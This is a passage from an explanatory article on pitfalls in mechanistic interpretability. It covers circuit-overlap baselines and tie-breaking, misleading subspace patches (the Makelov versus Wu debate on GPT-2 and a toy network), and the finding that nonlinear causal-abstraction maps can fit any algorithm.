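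The researchers listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit. The lists had a J of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by head number, which favours the same heads in both models. When the researchers broke ties at random, J fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. For groups of connections, J was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by score.

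High overlap can also be close to what chance would produce. Two searches on the same model gave an overlap score (J) of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections, but in the model with 75 percent of its weights at zero, random sets of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu therefore ask researchers to report how they selected the circuit, how they broke ties, what they compared and how much overlap to expect by chance.

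Some components in the same model belonged to the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Removing them lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99 percent. This selective effect is clearer evidence of what the components do than their overlap with another circuit.

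These difficulties arise even for single tasks with short prompts. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would move away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks because they had proved difficult to achieve. The team now prioritizes safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months.

### Patches that open an unused path

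Interventions can also mislead. Patching only one direction of a vector combines parts of two states into one that the model may never produce by itself, whereas patching the whole vector inserts a state the model produced for another prompt.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

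h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third does all the work. Now suppose that we patch a run where x is 1 with a run where x is 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The result is

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y′ = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output changes exactly as if this direction stored x, although the network normally doesn't use the second unit. The difference in the first unit has changed the value of the second.

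The same effect appears in GPT-2 small on sentences about Mary and John. Patching a direction in an MLP layer, trained to carry the order of the two names, removed 46.7 percent of the right name's lead over the other. Patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8 percent. Without the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the patch removed only 13.5 percent of the lead. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

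This may also explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may activate an unused path instead of changing the stored fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which clearly carries x. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8, so the test rejected the correct direction.

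That result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5. So the toy network can't show that the test works with either version. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units' axes swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that a real model is different because the rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream.

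Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts half the lead matters. But given the result of patching the whole layer, neither view gives us a reason to think that GPT-2 normally relies on it for the order of the names.

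A more general control is to compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole vector at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small changes and perpendicular parts,

effect of the whole vector = effect of the part + effect of the rest

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction in the last vector before the output moved the model's verdict on movie reviews 3.0 times as far as patching the whole vector did. The rest of the vector must therefore have pushed the verdict back by twice the whole vector's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it produces a chosen answer. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across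 fourteen models.

Even the direction that passed the test in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7 against 123.6 percent), so part of its effect may also come from the training. This concern applies less to the lookback experiments, because patching whole vectors gave the same answers as patching subspaces. It is more serious for the directions that seemed to determine whether corgis are "daxable", since the study found them by searching for swaps that changed the answer.

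### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Many of these experiments test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, an approach known as causal abstraction. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, such as which name appears twice, and look for a map φ that puts this variable in its own set of coordinates. They exchange those coordinates between two prompts and convert the vector back:

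h′ = φ⁻¹(exchange(φ(h)))

The exchange counts as a success if the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map makes every exchange succeed. The assumptions include that each layer's vectors still distinguish every input and that each layer has, for any required output, some vector that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and output a vector that makes the network give that answer.

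In practice, the exchange succeeded with nonlinear maps in 100 percent of cases on sentences like the one about Mary and John, even in untrained Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

One control is to test the map on new material. The nonlinear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Another control is to allow only linear maps, whose success followed the Pythia model's own progress much more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this restriction, as it reports no known example of a pretrained large language model with a causal variable in a nonlinear form. But linear maps would miss any such variable, and Sutter and colleagues admit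 having no formal justification for preferring linear maps.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps aren't a complete safeguard either, because they can connect unrelated features and so imitate the proposed variable. In one task, a map that combined a rotation with a more general linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations are more restrictive, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

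Running the same search on an untrained network helps show how much of the success comes from the learned map. Patches of whole vectors, like the one that produced the predicted "beer" in the lookback experiments, avoid this problem because they use no learned map.
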